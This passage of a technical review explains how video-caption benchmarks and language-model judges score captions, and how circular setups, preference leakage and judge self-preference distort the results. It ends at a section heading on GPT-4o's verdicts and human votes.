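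The small judge in VDCscore also has to recognize paraphrases. When Chai and colleagues replaced the last step with ROUGE, a word-overlap measure, the average scores of 15 captioners all fell between 6.2 and 7.6, so ROUGE barely distinguished them even though the answers were short.

People can write better questions, as Du and colleagues did for their test of captions for video generation. Their annotators wrote the questions while watching the videos and used captions by Gemini 1.5 Pro as a second source. They listed alternative answers where a caption could reasonably describe the same person as "the man on the left" or "the man wearing a black hat". GPT-4o then looks for the answers in the candidate caption and determines which scoring points the caption has earned.

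Du and colleagues also found a compromise for questions about sequences of actions. They group related movements in one question and give separate points for parts of the answer. For example, a caption can earn one point for mentioning that someone's arms move and another for describing how. A narrower question, such as "What happens after she drops her keys?", is impossible to answer if the caption never mentions the keys. A question about the whole sequence avoids this problem, but its answer is hard to mark.

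Each question is also rated as more or less important, depending on how much its answer matters for recreating the video. A question about the colour of the main character's dress is more important than one about the colour of the curtains behind her. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a prompt that listed what to cover, earned 84% of the points on the more important questions and 58% on the rest, a difference that an overall percentage would hide.

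### What newer benchmarks add

Newer benchmarks also check separate facts but report more than one number. *VCapsBench* (2025) has 109,796 yes-or-no questions about 5,677 videos, in 21 categories that range from actions to lighting and camera movement. The judge reads a caption and answers each question with "yes", "no" or "unanswerable". The benchmark uses the consensus of three runs to reduce random variation.

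The third option separates omissions from errors. Coverage is the share of questions that the caption gives any answer to, and the inconsistency rate is the share of those answers that are wrong. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the caption answers correctly, so accuracy = coverage × (1 − inconsistency rate). These are the results for three captioners, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge:

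| Captioner | Coverage | Inconsistency rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 54.7% | 17.5% | 45.1% |
| GPT-4o | 75.0% | 15.9% | 63.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.5% | 14.6% | 73.9% |

GPT-4o's accuracy is 18 points higher than LLaVA-Video-7B's, but the two make mistakes at almost the same rate. The gap comes almost entirely from coverage, so improving LLaVA-Video-7B would mainly mean getting it to describe more, which the accuracy figures alone would not show.

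The correct answer to most of the questions is "yes", so few of them test whether a caption has invented something, and a judge that tends to answer "yes" would seem more reliable than it is. Some questions also fit their categories poorly. A question about whether a white car is parked in front of a stop sign counts towards the colour score, and a question about a panning camera counts towards the action score.

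Gemini kept its lead when GPT-4.1 judged the captions, with one of the two Gemini models still scoring the highest accuracy in all 11 categories of content, colour and light. This is some evidence against simple favouritism by the judge, but Gemini's captions also helped to produce the questions, which *VCapsBench* acknowledges may have raised Gemini's coverage.

Longer captions generally covered more in these tests, but some captioners also made more errors as they wrote more. *VidCapBench* (2025), which uses 643 clips to test captions for video generators, therefore includes a score for conciseness. Xu and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o as the judge. Two open models, MiMo-VL and Kimi-VL, had similar scores for accuracy (15.8 and 15.4) and coverage (86.8 and 85.9), but MiMo-VL scored 7.5 for conciseness and Kimi-VL only 2.8.

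*CaReBench* (2025) has 1,000 videos with human-written captions that keep spatial and temporal descriptions apart, so a study can score objects and actions separately. In Xu and colleagues' results, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Qwen2.5-VL 7B, an older and smaller model, by 5 points on objects (F1 of 39.3 against 34.1) and by 11 points on actions (42.0 against 30.9). A test dominated by objects would understate Gemini's advantage.

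### Choosing the better of two captions

A judge that can't say whether a caption deserves 70 or 75 may still be able to say which of two captions is better. Comparing them directly also avoids the question of what a score of 70 means. With GPT-4o as the judge, the procedure is:

1. Send GPT-4o the frames or a reference, along with two captions labelled A and B. Leave out the names of the captioners.
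2. Ask which caption is better by a stated criterion, and allow a tie.
3. Send the same captions again in the opposite order.
4. Count a win only if the same caption wins both times. Otherwise, count a tie.

The third step is necessary because a judge may favour whichever caption comes first. Suppose that, over 100 videos, captioner X wins in both orders 45 times, captioner Y wins in both orders 30 times, and whichever caption comes first wins the other 25. X would win 70 to 30 if its captions always came first, but Y would win 55 to 45 if Y's did. Using both orders gives 45 wins for X, 30 for Y and 25 ties, and shows that position decided a quarter of the comparisons.

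A cheaper option is to judge each pair once, in random order. Over many videos this roughly balances the advantage of coming first, but it can't show which individual results depended on position. Wang and colleagues did this with human judges on DREAM-1K, asking them to imagine reading the captions to a blind person and to choose the more helpful one. The judges had to focus on events and give no extra credit for static details unless these helped explain an event. A GPT-4o judge needs similar instructions, because "better" could otherwise mean more accurate, more complete or better written.

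Direct comparison can reveal a difference that separate scores don't show. Tarsier-34B, Wang and colleagues' captioner, had an AutoDQ F1 of 36.3, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had 36.2. The annotators preferred Gemini's captions in 34.7% of comparisons and Tarsier-34B's in 28.0%, and rated the two equal in the rest.

It still takes many comparisons to detect a small difference. Wang and colleagues' newer captioner, Tarsier2-7B, won 23.2% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, lost 18.4% and tied the other 58.4%, even though the instructions discouraged ties. Wang and colleagues call this a slight advantage for Tarsier2-7B. *Tarsier2* (2025), the follow-up paper, used 250 clips for its human comparisons, and the percentages are consistent with 58 wins and 46 losses in a sample of that size. If the two captioners were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven more than a quarter of the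 time.

The number of requests also grows quickly when every pair of captioners is compared. With ten captioners and 1,000 videos, giving each caption an overall score takes 10,000 requests, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 90,000. Comparing nine of the captioners only with the tenth, again in both orders, takes 18,000, but the results then depend on which captioner is the common opponent. CapArena, a benchmark for image captions, also relies on head-to-head comparisons.

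A win shows only that one caption was better than the other. Both may be poor, and the result does not show what was wrong with the losing caption. Asking GPT-4o for reasons helps identify the problems, but counting particular errors still requires checking facts one at a time.

### Which design suits which purpose

The best choice depends on what someone will do with the score:

| Purpose | Suitable design | Main precaution |
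|---|---|---|
| Remove bad captions from a large set of short clips that have no references | An overall score from frames | Send enough frames to show the action, and have people check captions near the cut-off |
| Find out what a captioner gets wrong | Questions in separate categories | Have people write or check the questions |
| Count missing and unsupported events | Precision and recall, as in AutoDQ | Watch the video before calling an unsupported event false |
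| Score captions of several hundred words | Questions drawn from a detailed reference, as in VDCscore | Test a model that sees no video, and check separately for inventions |
| Choose between two similar captioners | Direct comparison in both orders | Report ties and the number of comparisons |

AutoDQ keeps at most ten events from each description, so it would need changes to handle captions as long as those in VDC. A 500-word caption may contain far more events, and the judge would have to select which ones to keep. Splitting the caption into passages and extracting events from each would avoid the limit but require more requests.

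F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which may not suit the purpose. Precision deserves more weight when the captions will train a video generator, since false details do more harm than omissions, while recall matters more when the captions are for blind viewers. Reporting both figures lets readers choose the balance. ARGUS, a benchmark for video captions, also reports invented details and omissions separately.

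Many studies will need two designs. A group that wants to caption a million clips could use overall scores to discard the worst captions, then check facts in a few hundred of the rest. To choose between two captioners, it could first compare them directly on the same few hundred clips, then use fact checks to find out why one did better.

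## How the same model gets into both sides of an evaluation

Authors rarely point out that their evaluation is circular. They may describe the training captions in one place and the judge in another, and leave it to whoever built the benchmark to explain where the references came from, so readers have to put these details together themselves. A model can get onto both sides by five common routes, and one study can contain several.

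### The judge scores its own captions

This route is the easiest to spot because the same model appears in both the results table and the paragraph on scoring. It inflates the judge's own scores, which makes every rival look further behind. The next section discusses how to measure the size of this effect.

In *Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward*, Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2024) trained a video model, LLaVA-Hound, on the GPT-4V captions of the same name. (The lead author is a different Zhang from LLaVA-Video's.) They had GPT-4V rate the model's captions from 0 to 6 for coverage and invented content. GPT-4V also rated its own captions, which served as the upper bound. But GPT-4V can penalize invented content only if it detects it, and frames that led to an error when it wrote a caption may well lead to the same error when it judges that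 caption, so the upper bound could easily be too high.

### The references come from the candidate or its teacher

Suppose a clip contains 10 events, and GPT-4o writes a reference that records 7 of them. A captioner trained on GPT-4o's captions reports 6 events, all among those 7. An independent captioner reports 8 events, 5 that are in the reference and the 3 that GPT-4o missed. Neither caption includes events that aren't in the clip, and the judge makes no mistakes.

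| | Trained on GPT-4o | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Measured recall | 6/7 = 86% | 5/7 = 71% |
| True recall | 6/10 = 60% | 8/10 = 80% |
| Measured precision | 6/6 = 100% | 5/8 = 62.5% |
| True precision | 100% | 100% |
| Measured F1 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| True F1 | 0.75 | 0.89 |

The independent captioner describes more of the clip but scores clearly lower. Its three extra events are real, but the scoring treats them as errors. If the reference also contained an invented event, the captioner trained on GPT-4o could earn credit for repeating it.

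This route is often hard to spot because you can't tell from a dataset's name which models helped make it. Researchers might write only that they trained a captioner on LLaVA-Video-178K and tested it on VDC. GPT-4o wrote the captions in LLaVA-Video-178K and drafted the references in VDC, so it is on both sides of the evaluation, though the researchers may never mention it.

### The test questions come from the candidate's family

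Whoever writes the questions decides which details count. This matters even when people wrote the descriptions that the questions come from.

Abdoli, Cilibrasi and Al-Shikh (2025), in *Understanding AI Evaluation Patterns*, had GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 write test questions from human descriptions of images. They also had Gemini 2.5 Pro write questions, then compared how similar the sets were in meaning. The GPT models' questions closely resembled one another, while Gemini's were markedly different, which suggests that models from the same family tend to write questions about similar things.

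A GPT captioner would probably do better on questions written by GPT, since a model that tends to ask about lighting probably also tends to describe it. This would inflate its coverage score. Abdoli and colleagues could not test this because they scored descriptions by only one model, from NVIDIA. Readers can check for this problem by finding the prompt that generated the questions, which is often in an appendix, and noting which model received it and what text that model worked from.

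### The captioner learned from the judge's captions

A judge may favour a captioner trained on its output, even when the references are perfect or absent. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in text answers rather than captions.

The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained three copies of a smaller model, Mistral-7B, each on a different large model's answers, and did the same with Qwen-2.5-14B. They used versions of both small models that had not had instruction training, because that training might already have exposed them to another model's answers. The trained models then answered questions from two standard sets, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, and the large models compared the answers in pairs.

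On AlpacaEval 2.0, the Mistral student of GPT-4o beat the student of Gemini in 55.1% of comparisons when GPT-4o was the judge, but in only 36.8% when Gemini was. Li and colleagues turn this gap into a preference leakage score:

- The two judges' average for GPT-4o's student is 45.95%. Its own teacher's figure is higher by 9.15 points, or 19.9% of the average.
- Gemini's student won 63.2% with Gemini as the judge and 44.9% with GPT-4o, an average of 54.05%. Its own teacher's figure is higher by 16.9% of the average.
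- The score is the mean of the two percentages, 18.4%.

This score can't show which judge is biased, because a fair GPT-4o and a heavily biased Gemini could produce the same gap. To find out, Li and colleagues had three people compare answers to 100 of the questions. Gemini favoured its students most, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama.

Averaged over both collections, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was −0.1% and 1.7%. A score near zero means that the two judges largely agreed about the students, perhaps because neither was biased or because they had similar preferences. Adding a judge from another company therefore doesn't guarantee an independent judgment.

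The closeness of the link between teacher and judge made a large difference. These are the scores for GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral students:

| Link between teacher and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The teacher had itself learned from the judge | 19.3% and 22.3% (two versions) |
| Different models from the same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

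The second row points to a risk in video captioning, where captioners are often trained on other captioners' output. For example, ShareCaptioner-Video was trained on GPT-4V's captions, so a model trained on ShareCaptioner-Video's captions learns indirectly from GPT-4V. In Li and colleagues' experiment, an extra step like this hardly weakened the effect.

The score also depended on how the student was trained. It was 23.6% for students that imitated the teacher's answers, but only 5.2% for students trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse. In DPO training, the large models only chose between existing answers and wrote none for the students to copy. When Li and colleagues mixed the teacher's answers with other data, leakage fell with the teacher's share, but they found no threshold below which it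 vanished.

GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama did about as well as guessing or worse when asked whether they recognised their own students, so asking the judge is not a useful test. A small classifier, however, could tell which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. Much of the signature it detected seems to be style, because the leakage between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their style.

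It is uncertain how far this carries over to captions. Math questions, which have definite answers, showed the least leakage, so a judge that checks separate events is probably less affected than one that gives an overall score. The effect on a real ranking may also be modest. Three Vicuna models, which learned from GPT output, ranked on average 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 is the judge, than on LMArena, where people vote.

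### The training reward is also the test score

A captioner trained on a judge's scores also learns the judge's mistakes. If the judge overrates confident remarks about mood, the captioner will learn to make them, and its score will rise on a test that uses the same judge. Readers can check for this by comparing the model, snapshot and prompt described for the reward with those described for the test.

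Sometimes readers can't tell from a paper's main text whether the same model scored captions in both training and testing. In *SynPO*, Dang, Ye and colleagues (2025) had a language model score several captions of each video for factuality, fluency and consistency, then used the best and worst as a training pair. They tested the captioner on VDC and another benchmark that relies on a language model for scoring, but they don't name the scoring model used in training or in testing in the main text.

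Dang and colleagues' training raised AuroraCap's rating for detailed captions on VDC from 1.70 to 2.04. They also tested the model on MSR-VTT, where people wrote the reference captions and a formula does the scoring, and its CIDEr score rose from 33.2 to 35.4. At least some of the gain therefore doesn't depend on a model's judgment, although CIDEr with one-sentence references is a poor measure of long captions.

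### LLaVA-Hound: a documented loop

LLaVA-Hound combines most of these routes. It mainly answers questions about videos, and GPT-4V's captions stand in for the videos in both training and testing:

1. GPT-4V captioned 900,000 videos, and LLaVA-Hound learned from the captions.
2. ChatGPT turned some of the captions into questions and answers. LLaVA-Hound learned from 240,000 of these.
3. LLaVA-Hound then wrote six answers to each of 20,000 questions. ChatGPT read the caption and the expected answer and scored each attempt from 1 to 5. Answers with at least 3 became good examples and the rest bad ones, which gave about 17,000 pairs for DPO.
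4. For the new test, ChatGPT again wrote questions from detailed captions and scored the answers. A score of at least 3 counted as correct.

The reward and the test used the same prompt, threshold and snapshot, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301. Zhang and colleagues chose this snapshot for the test because it had built the training pairs. Consistency is usually good in an experiment, but here it means that the same model both shaped the training and judged the result.

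They also tested the models on older questions about videos from the same collections. The older questions have one-word answers and don't depend on GPT-4V's captions. The table shows average accuracy on three collections, MSVD, MSR-VTT and TGIF, with the same ChatGPT snapshot as the judge:

| Model | Older questions | Questions from captions |
|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA, on which LLaVA-Hound builds | 71.0% | 34.4% |
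| LLaVA-Hound before reward training | 74.8% | 63.6% |
| LLaVA-Hound after reward training | 82.0% | 72.0% |

Before reward training, LLaVA-Hound led Video-LLaVA by less than 4 points on the older questions and by 29 on the new ones. Zhang and colleagues present the new test as better at separating models, and it may be, since some of the older questions are barely grammatical. But LLaVA-Hound had also been trained on a quarter of a million questions written by the model that wrote the new ones, from the same kind of caption. The style of the questions and the scoring prompt changed as well, so we can't tell from the table how much each difference contributed to the larger lead.

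Reward training, by contrast, added 7 points on the older questions and 8 on the new ones. When two other ChatGPT snapshots judged the answers to the older questions, the gains were 8 and 10 points. So the gain doesn't depend on one snapshot, though every judge was a version of ChatGPT. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that imitation causes more leakage than preference training.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether ChatGPT's scores were sound. They took 200 videos from each of three collections, with one question per video and two answers, one of which ChatGPT had preferred to the other. GPT-4V scored the 1,200 answers using the video frames. ChatGPT's average score was 2.9 and GPT-4V's was 3.5, and the correlation between their scores was 0.47. Excluding ties, GPT-4V preferred the same answer as ChatGPT more than 70% of the time.

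The check has two weaknesses. A content filter left 490 pairs in which GPT-4V had scored both answers, and GPT-4V agreed with ChatGPT's choice in only 286 of them (58%). It disagreed in 107 and gave equal scores in the other 97. More importantly, GPT-4V had written the captions that ChatGPT relied on. If it mistook a parrot for a toy when captioning, it could make the same mistake when scoring, and the two judges would agree on a wrong answer.

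Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2025) added a check by people in the published version, which has the same title. Annotators found wrong details in 14 of 75 captions and omissions in 8. They now sensibly recommend the test only for developing models and choosing training settings, and treat the scores as "indicative rather than definitive".

### Does human review or a second judge break the loop?

Authors often defend such designs by pointing out that people reviewed the references or that another judge gave similar results. Each of these checks helps but is not enough on its own.

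In the 10-event clip, a reviewer who only deletes false statements changes nothing, because all seven events in the reference are true. If the reviewer adds one of the three missing events, both captioners have a recall of 75%, but the one trained on GPT-4o still leads on F1, by 0.86 to 0.75. The independent captioner moves ahead only after two additions, by 0.82 to 0.80. Reviewers therefore have to add missing events, but they may not look for them when they start from a fluent draft. Even a perfect second judge would reproduce the original recall scores of 86% and 71%, because it would use the same reference.

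*Learning to Rank Caption Chains* provides a test of the defence. In its main experiment, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote detailed captions from the videos and from short human captions. It then added errors to each caption one at a time to produce a chain ordered from best to worst. Two small captioners, PerceptionLM-1B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, learned to rank the captions in each chain. Claude judged the results against its own detailed captions.

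Captions from people guided Claude's at the start. People later inspected a sample of 100 chains and found 11 in the wrong order. In 8 of these, the problem was an error in the detailed caption at the top. The inspection measured errors without correcting them, so similar errors presumably remain in the references.

*Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment* uses GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as its second judge. The rank correlations between its scores and Claude's were 0.72 for relevance (which covers accuracy), 0.62 for descriptiveness, 0.65 for the order of events and 0.45 for fluency. On one of the two video collections, ranking raised PerceptionLM's relevance from 6.72 to 7.67 in Claude's scores and from 3.65 to 5.14 in GPT-OSS's. The gain was larger under GPT-OSS, whereas it should have been smaller if Claude had simply been favouring its student.

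That is good evidence against bias in the judge, but not against bias from the references, because GPT-OSS appears to have used the same ones written by Claude. VDC is more informative because its references come from GPT-4o. PerceptionLM's accuracy on VDC rose from 38.2% to 44.5%, so it also improved when measured against references that Claude didn't write. Qwen's accuracy rose only from 44.3% to 45.3%, although its descriptiveness score from Claude had risen from 6.12 to 7.40, so part of its apparent improvement may have come from writing more like Claude.

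The study's main claim, that learning from the whole ranking beats DPO on the top two captions, is safer than this suggests. Both versions of the captioner learned from Claude, so any advantage this gives them should largely cancel out. It would not cancel out in the comparison with the untrained captioner, which people did not judge. People compared only the training methods, on 100 videos each time, and preferred ranking to DPO by 56 to 44. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 27% of the time.

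### An audit of roles

To audit a study, list every model in it against the six roles. Here are two completed examples:

| Role | Where to look | LLaVA-Hound, new test | Caption chains, main experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioner under test | Results table | LLaVA-Hound (answers questions) | PerceptionLM, Qwen2.5-VL |
| Author of the references | Paper that introduced the benchmark | GPT-4V (captions), ChatGPT (answers) | Claude, guided by human captions |
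| Writer of the test questions | Appendix with prompts | ChatGPT | None |
| Judge | Evaluation details | ChatGPT | Claude, with GPT-OSS as a check |
| Teacher | Training data, and the papers behind it | GPT-4V, ChatGPT | Claude |
| Source of reward | Training method | ChatGPT | Claude, through the order of each chain |

The references, questions and judge belong to the test. The captioner, its teacher and its reward belong to what is under test. A model or family that appears in both groups needs an explanation. A few rules make the audit more reliable:

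- Complete a separate column for each experiment. In a smaller comparison in the caption-chain study, GPT-OSS takes over from Claude as both teacher and judge.
- Record exact snapshots, and trace each dataset back to the model that wrote it, through more than one generation if necessary.
- Write "unknown" when the authors don't name a model. An empty cell looks too much like "none".
- For each comparison, check whether both captioners have the same link to the test. A shared link does less damage to their ranking than a link that only one of them has.

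## Measuring whether a judge favours its own captions

Suppose that GPT-4o scores two sets of captions for the same clips, and gives its own an average of 80 and a rival's an average of 70. That may be favouritism, but GPT-4o may also have written better captions. It helps to write each score as a sum:

score = caption quality + judge severity + bias for this pair + noise

Severity is how harsh or lenient the judge is towards all captioners. Bias is how much the judge raises or lowers one captioner's scores, and it is called self-preference when the judge and the captioner are the same model. Noise is random variation, which mostly averages out over many captions.

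Severity shifts both averages by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the 10-point gap. The gap is the difference in quality plus the difference in bias, and one judge's scores can't separate them. GPT-4o's captions might be 10 points better and scored without bias, equally good but favoured by 10 points, or 15 points better but marked down by 5. Scoring more clips makes the estimate of the gap more precise but doesn't show how much of it is bias.

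A second judge can reveal bias, but not which judge is biased. Suppose the rival also scores both sets, and gives GPT-4o's captions 62 and its own 60. That is a gap of 2 points, where GPT-4o's scores had a gap of 10. Both judges read the same captions, so the 8-point difference must come from bias. GPT-4o could be favouring its own captions by 8 points, the rival could be favouring its own by 8, or the 8 points could be split between them. Finding out which requires a measure of quality that depends on neither judge.

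The sum also assumes that all judges use the scale in the same way. A judge that scores every caption between 70 and 80 will show smaller gaps than one that uses the whole range, even if it is no fairer.

### Asking a model to compare its own text with others'

The simplest design does not measure quality separately. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles that already had human-written summaries. Each model then chose the better summary in each pair, one of them its own, without being told who had written which. It judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged its confidence in its own summary.

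For every pair of models, the average confidence with which each preferred its own summaries added up to more than 1. If GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's with an average confidence of 0.7, and GPT-3.5 judges quality the same way, GPT-3.5 should prefer its own with an average confidence of only 0.3. A higher total means that at least one of them favours its own summaries. Panickssery and colleagues therefore treat the totals as evidence of self-preference even without human ratings.

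Such a total can also arise when neither model favours itself. Suppose GPT-4 writes better summaries than Llama 2 and reliably rates them higher, so its confidence in its own is 0.9. Llama 2 can't distinguish between the summaries, so its confidence in its own is 0.5, and the total is 1.4. This is a realistic worry, because Llama 2 reversed its choice in 89% of cases when the order of the summaries changed, compared with 25% for GPT-4.

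*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) measured how much this kind of uncertainty contributes to apparent self-preference. It reproduced experiments from four well-known papers and compared the results with a control group of matched outputs. On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. Half of the experiments lost statistical significance, and 44% should have shown no bias or a negative one. Some bias remained, but large figures from simple comparisons deserve suspicion, especially when the judge is a weak model.

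### Comparing the judge with trusted labels

Two studies from 2025 compare a judge's choices with labels from other sources. Both lead authors are named Chen, but neither is the Chen of ShareGPT4Video.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used tasks whose answers can be checked, including maths problems, multiple-choice questions and short programs. Eleven open models judged their own answers against those of seven others, including GPT-4o. When exactly one of the two answers is right, a judge's vote for its own answer is legitimate if that answer is the right one and harmful if it is not.

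The largest judge, Qwen2.5-72B, did well by one measure and badly by the other. When it chose its own answer to a maths problem, it was right to do so 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures are possible because its own answer was rarely the wrong one. Suppose that only its answer is right on 960 of 1,000 problems, and only its rival's is right on the other 40. If it chooses its own answer in 950 of the 960 cases and 34 of the 40, then 950 of those 984 choices are correct (97%), but it has still chosen its own answer in 85% of the cases where that answer was wrong.

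Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but they tended to favour their own wrong answers more often when judging. Writing out reasoning before the verdict reduced this tendency, and models trained for long reasoning had the lowest rates of it.

The 86% may arise because the model repeats its mistakes when it judges, rather than because it favours answers it wrote. GPT-4V could have done the same when it rated its own captions. The model would then prefer the wrong answer whoever had written it. This still counts as bias in the calculation above, since the judge overrates its own work, but rewording the answer wouldn't remove it. Clearer frames might remove it when the judge is rating captions.

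Captions have no answer key, so measuring a judge's bias needs a substitute. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a majority vote of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 for open-ended questions and translation. It measures bias as the win rate the judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the vote gives those answers.

One of their results shows why the vote is useful. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B each compared its own answers with the other's. Qwen gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3%, while Llama gave Qwen's answers 50.0%, so with only these two judges Qwen might seem to favour itself slightly. But the vote gave Qwen's answers 54.5%, and by that standard Qwen underrated its own answers by about 2 percentage points.

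The measured bias was much larger in small models. In comparisons with Llama-3.1-70B, it was 41.7 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) and 2.1 points for the version with 14 billion. Here too, poor judgement can look like favouritism. If the smallest model's answers deserve to win 8% of the time and it chooses winners at random, it will pick its own answers 50% of the time, and its bias score will be 42 points. Subtracting the true win rate corrects for differences in quality, but not for the judge's inability to recognise them.

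The vote also only approximates people's judgements. Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues had people compare 100 pairs of answers by two Llama models. The larger model's win rate was 63% when people judged and 66% by the vote, and the two methods agreed on 74 pairs. That 3-point error is larger than the bias measured for the 14-billion model, so the small bias figures are best read as close to zero. This particular vote would also be a poor reference for testing GPT-4o, because GPT-4o mini is one of the voters. If both models favour certain phrasing, the vote would count that preference as quality. The researchers avoided this problem by testing other kinds of models.

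### Regression on human ratings

With human ratings of the same texts, a regression can estimate severity, use of the scale and bias together. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, fit this equation (slightly simplified here) to the scores of nine judges:

judge's score = α + δ + β × human rating + γ × own + λ × family + noise

The constant α is the same for all judges, and δ is the judge's severity. β is how strongly its scores follow the human ratings. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the text and 0 otherwise, so γ is the judge's self-preference. "Family" is 1 if another model from the same family wrote it, so λ is family preference. The full version also adjusts for the criterion, such as completeness or conciseness.

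In one of the paper's illustrations, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. If people rate two texts 0.5 and the judge wrote one of them, the judge gives the other text 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and its own 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65. If its own texts were bad enough, a judge with this bias could still give them a lower average than its rivals' texts, and nobody would notice the bias without the human ratings.

The nine judges also wrote the texts, answers and summaries for 596 prompts. Three trained annotators rated each text on up to six criteria. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all scored their own texts higher than the human ratings justified. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own texts too low.

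This is better evidence about GPT-4o than the designs above, but it depends on how precise the human ratings are. The annotators' agreement averaged 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. All three gave the same rating 81% of the time, but most ratings were high, so much of that agreement would be expected by chance. With imprecise ratings, the regression corrects too little for quality. If a model's texts are 10 points better than the rest and the ratings account for only 6, the other 4 can end up in γ and look like self-preference. That would inflate the figures for strong models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It is a less convincing explanation for GPT-3.5 Turbo's figure, because that model was one of the weaker ones in the group.

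### Using the other judges as the yardstick

Koyama and colleagues measured self-preference on image captions without human ratings. Their method, Philautia-Eval (*philautia* is Greek for self-love), has a group of models caption the same images and then score all the captions. The average scores go into a table with a row for each captioner and a column for each judge. The method then standardises the table twice, which means subtracting the average from a set of numbers and dividing by their standard deviation:

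1. Standardise each column. This removes the judge's severity and puts all judges on the same scale.
2. Standardise each row. This removes the captioner's quality, as estimated by the judges together.

What remains is how much a judge likes a captioner compared with how much the other judges do. When judge and captioner are the same model, the result is its philautia score. In this invented example, models A, B and C judge one another, and each cell lists the scores from judges A, B and C in that order:

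| Captions by | Average scores | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90, 70, 60 | 1.22, 0.71, 1.22 | **0.71**, −1.41, 0.71 |
| B | 80, 70, 50 | 0, 0.71, −1.22 | 0.22, **1.10**, −1.32 |
| C | 70, 40, 55 | −1.22, −1.41, 0 | −0.55, −0.85, **1.40** |

Judge A's three scores average 80 with a standard deviation of 8.16, so step 1 converts its 90 to (90 − 80)/8.16 = 1.22. The bottom row then averages −0.88 with a standard deviation of 0.63, so step 2 converts judge C's 0 to 0.88/0.63 = 1.40.

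Judge A gives its own captions 90, the highest score in the table, but has the lowest philautia score because judge C also scores A's captions highly. Judge C gives its own captions only 55 and ranks A's above them. Its philautia score is still the highest, because the other two judges rank C's captions clearly last.

In the top row, the judges almost agree about A's captions after step 1, but step 2 stretches their small differences until they are as spread out as those in any other row. A philautia score of 1.4 may therefore reflect a large distortion or a tiny one, so such scores can't be converted into points and subtracted from a judge's score.

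For the real study, 12 models each wrote a one-sentence caption for 4,500 photographs. All 12 then scored all 54,000 captions using Tong and colleagues' G-VEval prompt, once with human-written references and once without, which makes 1,296,000 scores. Correcting for severity was essential: DeepSeek-VL2's average score was 0.82 out of 1 and that of another judge, Molmo, was 0.49. These are the philautia scores of six of the models:

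| Model | With references | Without references |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 1.12 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 1.08 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.36 | 1.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.64 | 1.84 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.02 | 3.03 |

All 12 models had positive scores in both settings. If positive and negative scores were equally likely, all 12 would be positive only about once in 4,000 tries, so some self-preference seems to be normal among these models. GPT-4o's self-preference score was the second lowest with references and the third lowest without.

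With 12 judges, a philautia score can't exceed √11, or about 3.32. A model reaches that limit only when the other 11 judges agree exactly and it alone differs. InternVL's score of 3.02 is close to the limit, and its own opinion accounts for about three quarters of the variance in the judges' opinions of its captions. GPT-4o scores 0.55, and its own opinion accounts for less than 3% of the variance for its captions.

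One unusual judge can considerably change another model's result. LLaVA-1.5's marks for Qwen2.5-VL's captions came out at −3.25, the lowest value in the table. This widened the spread of scores in that row and made Qwen's preference for its own captions look small. When Koyama and colleagues left LLaVA-1.5 out, Qwen's score rose from 0.49 to 0.93, so its apparent advantage over GPT-4o probably means nothing.

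A preference shared by the judges is harder to detect. If several of them had learned from GPT-4o's output to favour its style, their high marks would count as evidence that its captions are good. GPT-4o's high marks for its own captions would then look normal, and its philautia score would fall. In this study, DeepSeek-VL2 and GPT-4o did favour each other's captions. GPT-4o's low score therefore depends partly on the other 11 models, and a different group might produce a different score.

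It is also unclear why references reduced the score for GPT-4o but raised it for Gemini. A reference gives the judge facts it may have missed in the image, so the judge should rely less on its own interpretation of the image. Consistent with this, scores fell for GPT-4o, Qwen and DeepSeek, but they rose for Gemini, LLaVA-1.5 and two others. Since every score depends on all the judges, a change in one model's score may reflect changes in the others.

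### GPT-4o's verdicts and human votes

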